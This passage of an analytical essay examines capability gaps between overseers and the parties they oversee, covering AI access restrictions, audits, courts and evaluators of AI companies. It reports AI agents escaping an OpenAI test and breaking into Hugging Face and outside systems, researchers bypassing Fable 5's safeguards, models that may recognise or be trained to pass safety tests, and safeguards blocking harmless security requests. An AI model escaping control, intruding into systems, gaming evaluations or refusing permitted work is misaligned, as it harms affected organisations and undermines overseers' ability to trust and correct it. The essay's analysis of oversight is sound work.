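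The scale also leaves out most of the checklist. It doesn't measure how strong an organisation's models are or how much it can run them. OpenAI was the most used supplier among both firms (76%) and authorities (48%), so many supervisors may have had much the same models as the firms they supervised. Authorities said they were held back by a lack of training (48%), a lack of talent (47%), and technology and infrastructure (45%). Nearly half used no cloud computing. These authorities would probably gain less from better models than from people who can use the ones they have, even for the supervisory tools that some are already piloting.

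### Who could use Mythos, and when

Three months after the survey closed, differences in when organisations got access to a model became the most visible part of the gap. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and restricted it to selected organisations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, these were twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and forty other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, lists the bank JPMorgan Chase among the recipients. At least one large bank therefore had a model that most financial supervisors could not have tested.

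Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had early access to Mythos Preview and published its findings within days. It concluded that the model was a significant advance in hacking ability, but could not be certain whether it could break into well-defended systems. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

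Headcount does not explain the difference, since the British institute had over a hundred technical staff and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of such models, had more than 125 staff in all. But The Decoder reported that the institute could pay above standard rates, had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had already tested at least sixteen models. The AI Office had rigid pay scales and had recently struggled to fill senior posts. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the institute had a proven record and the AI Office was an unknown quantity. Good staff can help an overseer obtain a model as well as use it, so the rows of the checklist affect one another.

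By 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access. The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's, since Schaefer reports that Washington opposed expanding access on security grounds. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the Commission its own cybersecurity model. The Commission could not yet compel Anthropic to grant access because, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the AI Office's enforcement powers would begin only in August. A spokesman said the Commission would then make sure it got access if it needed it.

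On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing US agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, starting with trusted partners the government helps choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

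During this window, a defendant's lawyers might be using a weaker model than the government's experts. The same order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it envisages making covered models available to federal agencies. The window is meant for evaluating security risks, and prosecutors may never get to use the models, but a defence lawyer would have good reason to ask whether they had.

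### The interruption in June and access in Europe

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Three days later, both were offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive had barred access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Accounts of the episode, such as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), often say instead that the US government shut the models down worldwide.

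A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, an interested party, objected that weaker public models could do the same and that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let a set of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The Commerce Secretary confirmed in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that exports no longer needed a licence.

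An inspectorate that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it without warning for nearly three weeks. American overseers would have lost it too, although the directive was not aimed at them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Legal permission to use a model can change overnight, so an overseer should know which model it would switch to and how much worse its work would be.

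ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos in September. On the 10th, an EU spokesman confirmed that the agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier and that version 5.1 would stay closed for now. That promise may explain why CEPS already counted ENISA among the model's users in June. A measure of the access gap should use the date when an overseer's staff can first run the model, which may be months after the announcement.

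ENISA advises on cybersecurity, while the AI Office enforces the AI Act and by October was using its new powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, describes how the Office requested information from both companies after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Even full replies would give the Office only descriptions of the models, which are less useful for oversight than a chance to test them.

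### The case for restriction

There is good reason to keep a model like Mythos from most people, including most overseers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Each additional user creates another opportunity for theft or misuse, and an agency with weak security could make its own country less safe by obtaining the model. Software companies also need time to fix the flaws it finds, so it makes sense for defenders to have it before attackers do. CEPS accepts this logic but objects that the head start went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be included. That is a reason to choose the recipients differently, perhaps through one of the proposals for shared access, but it doesn't weaken the case for restricting the model.

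The restriction also affects many overseers less than it might seem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so an auditor using Fable 5 to read contracts would have lost little by not having Mythos 5. An inspector with the same subscription who was testing the security of a bank's software would have faced a much larger access gap, because Fable 5's safeguards deliberately blocked many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

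### Models that outsiders cannot see

When the overseen party is an AI developer, nobody outside the company may have used its best model. Anthropic, for example, had government bodies and private organisations test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before its release on 9 June. Anyone who compared their own tools with the best public model during those weeks was underestimating what Anthropic had. The delay before outsiders can use a model may be much longer if the company never intends to sell it.

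In July 2026, AI agents running on a pre-release model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, produced a 91-page report on the incident. The law scholar Kevin Frazier writes in *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They had skilled staff, but OpenAI controlled their data and much of their computing budget. Frazier says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how deeply the agents got into the company's own systems. He fears a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford enough AI can do the research needed to hold its developers to account.

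The law may not cover such models. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put it on the market. The Decoder notes that under the EU's guidelines, internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A developer that ran its European service on a secret model would presumably be covered, while one that used the model only for its own research might not be.

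For a company that develops AI models, the best public model is only a lower bound on the capability it has internally. It is safer to assume that the company already has its next release, and then check whether oversight would still work if it were two releases ahead.

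## Audits: where the auditor must match the client

A financial audit is the easiest of the five institutions to break into parts, because auditors already work in steps. They look for *material* misstatements in the accounts, meaning errors or lies large enough to change an investor's decision. Some steps work about equally well however capable the managers are, while others require the auditor to be able to do what the managers did.

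### From risk assessment to opinion

An auditor starts with *risk assessment*, deciding where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. At a hotel chain, that might be the value of the buildings and the cash takings of the bars. The auditor needs some parity with the managers, because someone who doesn't understand a business can't tell where a loss could be hidden. The managers also remember what the auditor examined last year, and AI could help them predict what the auditor will examine next.

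In *sampling*, the auditor picks some invoices or other records and compares them with evidence such as delivery notes. Picking the records at random takes almost no analytic capacity, but recognising a forged delivery note can take a lot.

An *outside confirmation* requires the least parity between auditor and client of any audit step. The auditor asks a bank, customer or lawyer directly what the company holds or is owed.

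*Analytical review* compares the company's figures with what the auditor would expect them to be. A hotel chain with 1,000 rooms that are 70% full at an average of €100 a night should earn about €26 million a year from them, so accounts showing €40 million need explaining. The check is robust if the auditor can get the occupancy and prices from a source independent of the company. If the company supplies them, a good AI system could make invented bookings agree with invented laundry bills and wages, and an auditor would need considerable skill to notice.

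The auditor also has to test management's estimates, such as how many customers will never pay or what an unusual asset is worth, and this step comes closest to needing full parity with the client.

Finally, the auditor forms an *opinion*. Before signing, it usually has to argue with the managers about what they should correct. The managers present their case at length and nobody presents the opposite case, which could sway the auditor even if every earlier step went well.

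### A bank balance and a fair value

Suppose the hotel chain reports that it has €40 million in the bank. The auditor can find out whether this is true by asking the bank. This works however good the chain's AI is, as long as the auditor has reached the real bank and its staff are honest.

The chain also owns a stake in an unlisted booking company. It reports this at *fair value*, the price the stake would fetch in an orderly sale, although nobody has offered to buy it. The managers predict that it will pay them €10 million next year and 2% more each year after that. They discount these payments at 9% a year, because money later is worth less than money now and the payments may never come. The value is then

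10 / (0.09 − 0.02) ≈ €143 million

At a discount rate of 8%, the value would be €167 million. The auditor can check the division in seconds, but competent people could defend either rate, and the choice changes the value by €24 million.

A company with much better AI than its auditor can exploit this by valuing the stake under thousands of combinations of growth rates, discount rates and comparable companies, keeping the combination that gives the figure its managers want, and writing a justification for each assumption. The auditor sees only that combination, in which nothing looks unreasonable, and would have to value the stake again to test the figure properly. Auditors can get some help from comparing last year's estimates with what happened, which lets them notice managers who are always too optimistic. But if nobody sells the stake, they may wait a very long time for a result to compare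 with the estimate.

### Why better forgeries call for larger samples

The need for parity is easier to quantify in sampling. A company has 10,000 invoices, of which 100 (1%) are false. An auditor who recognises every forgery draws 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are genuine is about 0.99^60, or 55%, so the chance of drawing at least one false invoice is about 45%.

Now suppose that the company uses AI to make better forgeries, and half of them survive inspection. The chance that any one draw exposes a forgery falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance that the whole sample exposes at least one falls to about 26%. The auditor would have to inspect about 120 invoices to get back to 45%. In general, if p is the share of false invoices, d the detection rate and n the size of the sample, the chance of exposing at least one is

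1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

When the chance of finding a forgery in any one sampled invoice is small, halving the detection rate roughly doubles the necessary sample. If inspection caught only one forgery in ten, the auditor would need about 600 invoices to do as well as with 60 and perfect detection.

An auditor's AI tool could read all 10,000 invoices and still miss every forgery. If each of the 100 forgeries had a separate 50% chance of getting past the tool, it would almost certainly catch some. But the forgeries may all come from one template, which the company may have tested on the same tool beforehand, and then a tool that misses one will probably miss them all. Contacting the customers named on 60 invoices would restore the original 45% chance of catching at least one forgery, however good the forgeries looked, provided that the customers exist, reply honestly and keep decent records.

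### Wirecard and the missing confirmation

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts after the two banks disowned the documents meant to prove the balances.

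In earlier years, the trustee had supposedly kept much of the cash at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked OCBC directly about the money between 2016 and 2018, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY said the fraud was elaborate and involved several parties around the world. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, including listed ones.

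A letter to the bank in Singapore would probably have helped much more than better analysis. KPMG, another large accounting firm, reported in April 2020 after a special audit that it could not establish whether much of the revenue from Wirecard's outside partners was real, because it could not get the underlying data. Without that data, even the best model would have had nothing to analyse. As with Madoff, the decisive check required the overseer to bypass the party it oversaw, and it would have been about as easy if Wirecard had employed much cleverer accountants.

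The case also shows that a company can fake a confirmation if it supplies the address the auditor writes to. AI makes it easier to fake a bank's website or a manager's voice on the phone. Auditors need a secure way to reach the bank, which they can have without matching the company's analytic capacity.

### What inspectors find when they check auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects some of their audits every year. Its most closely watched figure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that the rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in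 2025. In 2025, Deloitte and EY were each at 5%, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates of 34% and 33%, although BDO's had been 86% two years earlier.

Other audits have higher deficiency rates. The PCAOB reports a rate of 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. In 2025, inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

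These rates do not estimate how many company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, and it cautions in its report on Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026) that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contain a material misstatement. At both BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common deficiencies were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that other checks relied on. Testing estimates is the step that most needs parity between auditor and client, and auditors were struggling with it before any large gap in AI had opened up.

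The improvement at the four largest firms is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Anthropic's model Claude calculated the odds and the post's author checked them, a small example of an overseer borrowing analytic capacity. If the trend of earlier years had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%. The author suspects that the regulator has weakened. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms may privately challenge findings before publication. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but none explaining this one.

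The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. A longer series also makes the 8% rate look less strange, since Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives 12% for the same four firms in 2020. But enforcement fell sharply at about the same time. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair left in July and five under the acting chair who followed. Better audits and weaker inspections would both lower the deficiency rate, so investors cannot tell from the rate alone which they are getting.

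### Whether AI improves audits

EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Such investment could narrow the access gap, but accounting firms have been slow to measure whether it does. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reviewed how Britain's six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm can know how many of its staff use a tool but not whether they catch more misstatements with it.

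The best-known statistical evidence is older and fairly encouraging. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and colleagues, 2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to work out how many AI specialists the 36 largest American audit firms had hired, then checked how often the firms' clients later had to restate (formally correct) their accounts. A large increase in AI hiring (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5% fall in the likelihood of a restatement, a 0.9% fall in audit fees and, after four years, about 7% fewer accounting staff.

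A 5% fall means about 95 restatements where there would otherwise have been 100. That is useful but modest, and some of it may come from other improvements at the firms that hired AI specialists. Restatements also count only the misstatements that somebody eventually found. The data predate today's language models and do not measure the clients' AI, so they cannot show what happens when a client improves faster than its auditor.

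Companies adapt to the machines that read their reports. Cao, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used download records from the SEC's public database to estimate which companies' filings attracted the most automated readers. These companies made their filings easier for software to process. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then also cut down on the listed words, relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose dictionary.

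These companies' businesses did not have to improve for the software to rate them more favourably. The study concerns investors' software and choice of words, so it does not show that companies deceive auditors' tools in the same way. But a client that can buy its auditor's fraud-detection software could practise fooling it, much as the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to fool a fixed judge. Auditors would therefore benefit from varying their tests and keeping some secret.

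### Auditing AI companies

Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules and write to banks for confirmation. Auditors of AI companies have much less to work with, and demand for them is about to grow. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

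The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. She argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies do report scores on tests of this, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on the tests.

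METR's reviews of Anthropic give the clearest picture so far of what an auditor can do under these conditions. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that partly concerned *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Risk Report* (2026) argues from a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment, present across many situations and unknown to the company, is very unlikely. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

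In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

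An auditor might approve a client because it has limited capability or because it has good safeguards, but the first reason stops holding once the client becomes more capable. An auditor who approves a company's accounts because the company is too small to do much damage will have to start again when it grows.

*Detection rates* explain the rest of the reviewers' caution. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's argument relies on treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing, that the tests never raise a false alarm, and that they find nothing. If the tests would catch 90% of misaligned models, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch only 20%, it falls to about 8%, so the clean result means very little. An auditor therefore has to judge how good the tests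 are, which takes much the same expertise as designing them. Auditors of fair-value estimates face the same problem, but they have market prices or past sales to help them.

For their misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the result as relatively lightweight. In other reviews, METR had independent evidence and used it well. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. It found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported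 it.

In March, METR (2026) also reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, relying partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record offers no reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally, or about a harm that would come without warning.

### More access and more redaction

In October, Anthropic began giving METR much more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to "close the gap" between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, which is close to a definition of rough cognitive parity. Government bodies also test models, but a private evaluator with this access can examine how a company works as well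 as what it releases.

The first results suggest that the access was worth having, since they include the kind of disagreement an audit is supposed to produce. After seeing extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

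Readers cannot fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic, however. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the evidence an outside reader would most want to see. Better access narrows the gap between the auditor and the company, but the public must still trust the auditor's judgment, so it becomes more important to know whom the auditor depends on.

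### Who pays the auditor

Companies pay their own financial auditors, and an auditor that is too difficult may lose the client. The auditor may therefore notice a violation and not report it, which compounds the problem of violations it fails to detect. If an auditor detects 40% of the violations it examines and reports all of them, 40% come to light. If a gap between the auditor's AI and the client's halves detection, and fear of losing the client halves reporting, only 10% do.

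They can also reinforce each other. An auditor with its own valuation of the booking company can tell the managers that €167 million is wrong and explain why. Without a valuation, an auditor that only suspects the figure is too high must risk the client relationship on that suspicion, and will find it much easier to accept that reasonable people differ. Low fees may make this worse by leaving less money for the tools and people needed to produce a valuation.

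*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) shows how much payment can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The auditors became more honest without better instruments. Because the changes were made together, the effect of payment alone can't be isolated. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a valuation or an AI model.

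Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers flatly that it is not. METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

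Gyges is a hostile critic and admits that some of the argument about METR's funding is conjecture. METR's record is also better than the criticism would predict, since an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to have told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR endorsed the company's main conclusion each time, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that the risk was high. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the misalignment review but did not use it, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

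Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. That would remove one conflict of interest, but it would not settle who chooses the evaluator, who can dismiss it, and who decides what it may publish. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

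## Courts: where the two parties must match each other

A court can work well even if the judge understands the subject much less than either party does. Suppose a woman sues a manufacturer because she believes its electric heater burned down her house. The judge has never studied fires or electronics, but if the manufacturer's engineer misreads the burn marks, the woman's engineer has every reason to point it out. The judge only has to decide which engineer answers the other's objections better. In this *adversarial* system, which prevails in English-speaking countries, the parties find the evidence and attack each other's case while the judge mostly listens.

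Courts, like debates between AI systems, depend on the two sides being roughly equal, and they break down completely if one side never turns up. In the United States, more than 70% of people sued over debts lose by default because they do not respond (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*). Many of these suits have no merit, but if nobody objects, the judge may never learn, for example, that the defendant paid the debt years ago.

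### From complaint to appeal

The woman's case begins with *pleading*, when she files a complaint that sets out what happened and what she wants from the court. In US federal courts, the complaint must state enough facts to make her claim plausible. Cheap AI probably narrows the gap between the parties more here than at any later stage, because she already knows what happened on the night of the fire and mainly needs help putting it into the proper form. She is still less likely than the manufacturer's lawyers to notice if the model invents a precedent.

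Next, the parties disclose documents to each other. The manufacturer's files may contain an engineer's warning about the heater, but the manufacturer searches those files itself and decides which documents answer her request. Curl and colleagues describe how both sides abuse this process, one by asking for far too much and the other by burying the relevant pages among irrelevant ones. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page used at trial.

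If the manufacturer sends 500,000 pages, a good model could let the woman search all of them, which she could never do by hand. A weak model might miss the warning because the engineer described the fault in unusual terms. If the manufacturer has withheld the warning, no model can find it, and she has to notice a trace of it, such as a reply to a missing email, and persuade the judge to order another search.

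Expert evidence requires the closest match between the parties. The manufacturer's experts could simulate the fire under thousands of assumptions and present the version in which a candle started it. The woman's expert can expose this, but only with the data, software and time to rerun the simulation. Otherwise, her expert can offer the judge only general doubts about the manufacturer's detailed analysis.

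During argument, lawyers question witnesses and apply the law to the evidence. Better AI can find more useful precedents and test many versions of a speech beforehand. It helps less when a witness says something unexpected and the lawyer has to respond within seconds.

On appeal, judges generally work from the evidence given at trial, so an expert the woman could not afford then will rarely help her now. The advocates can also study the judges. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* describes how Neal Katyal prepared to argue against President Trump's tariffs before the US Supreme Court. He used an AI system trained on every question the justices had asked in oral argument for 25 years, and said that it predicted a way to win over the chief justice. His account of his own victory is weak evidence that the system made a difference. But the justices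 could not easily do the same to him, because there is much less public material on advocates. A justice may hear 70 cases a year for decades, while most advocates at the court argue between five and twenty in total. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has also said that she does not use generative AI because it would be insecure.

### Repeat players and the difference a lawyer makes

The manufacturer has probably faced lawsuits over its heaters before, while the woman may never sue anyone again. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter argued that this difference shapes the whole legal system. He called parties like the manufacturer *repeat players* and parties like the woman *one-shotters*. Insurers, prosecutors and finance companies are usually repeat players, while accident victims, divorcing spouses and people accused of crimes are usually one-shotters.

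Repeat players can prepare for a dispute before it starts, for example by writing the contract. They know the specialists and the court's staff, and can build a reputation for not giving in. They can also take risks. A company with 500 similar lawsuits can absorb a loss in any one of them, while a one-shotter with everything at stake may have to accept a poor settlement.

Galanter thought repeat players could shape the law in their favour by settling cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting those likely to set a good one. He cited figures showing that the US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

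Cheap AI gives a one-shotter some of the expertise that repeat players have, but it cannot spread her risk over 500 cases or give her a reason to care about future cases. It may even strengthen the repeat player's influence over precedent, because a company with records of 10,000 disputes could train a model to predict which new ones to settle quietly.

Galanter presented his argument as speculation. Twenty-five years later, the comment *A Classic at 25* (1999) objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing mattered in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly came out ahead. This is hard to show because parties and lawyers choose each other. If an expensive lawyer wins more often, it may be because she turns down weak cases.

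Philadelphia unintentionally avoided this problem when it changed how it assigned lawyers to murder defendants. From April 1993, the public defenders' office was assigned every fifth defendant who could not afford a lawyer, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the two groups' results in cases from 1994 to 2005 in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* The sample contained 3,412 defendants, according to *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (2012).

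The public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment, they found far smaller effects. Anderson had worked for part of the same defenders' organisation for eight years, but comparing lawyers assigned by rotation leaves much less room for bias than comparing lawyers chosen by clients.

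The public defenders worked in pairs, had investigators, and could hire some expert witnesses from their own budget, while the appointed private lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. The defenders were not necessarily cleverer, but they had more analytic capacity, and this changed the results of the most serious trials a city holds. The study cannot show whether the additional acquittals were correct. It also predates modern AI, so it cannot show how much a better model would add to a good legal team.

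### How far a stronger advocate can sway an AI judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested unequal AI advocates directly in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which extends an earlier conference paper, *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. They used AI models as both judges and advocates. They chose fifteen hard cases, meaning appeals in which at least one of the real judges had dissented. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland.

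The advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and named the winner. There were about 24,000 trials and 20 judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason.

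Because each advocate appeared on both sides of each case, an advocate whose arguments made no difference would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far each judge departed from this. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials, the judge's *persuadability* for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if the same one always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25.

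All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one's win rate was typically between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to more than 90%. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

These figures understate how much a party has at stake. Suppose a claimant would win 70% of the time with the stronger advocate and 50% with the weaker one. The stronger advocate then wins 70% of the time for the claimant and 50% for the defendant, an average of 60%. That is only ten percentage points better than even, but swapping advocates changes the claimant's chances by twenty. If the stronger advocate's average were 90%, the swap would change them by eighty.

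A judge can be hard to persuade and still be unreliable. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it reversed its decision in 58% of the trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 11%.

Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge an argument only for the side it had previously decided against, in a fresh prompt that did not mention the earlier decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, changed its answer 7% of the time, and Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, 93%. The better judges seem to have formed their own view of the case, while some of the weaker ones probably could not tell which argument was better. A court that used a weak model to screen undefended debt claims would therefore take a considerable risk.

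Some of the stronger advocates' success came from better legal points. When the researchers made an advocate argue against a copy of itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the AI judges were also responding to something other than the legal points. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently did.

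Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, but they say someone should. A human judge can interrupt, ask the weaker side for its answer to a strong point, and recognise tricks after years of hearing lawyers. But a judge with fifty cases to decide this month may rely on whichever brief is clearer. Style alone swayed readers in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, though those readers had no legal training.

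The experiment also left out most of a lawsuit. The advocates could not reply to each other, question witnesses or dispute the facts. Real judges had disagreed about all fifteen cases, so a decision that changed with the advocate was not necessarily wrong. A stronger advocate would presumably matter less in an easy case. Still, for a court considering an AI judge or assistant, the experiment is direct evidence that the party with the better model may gain an advantage.

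### More people suing without lawyers

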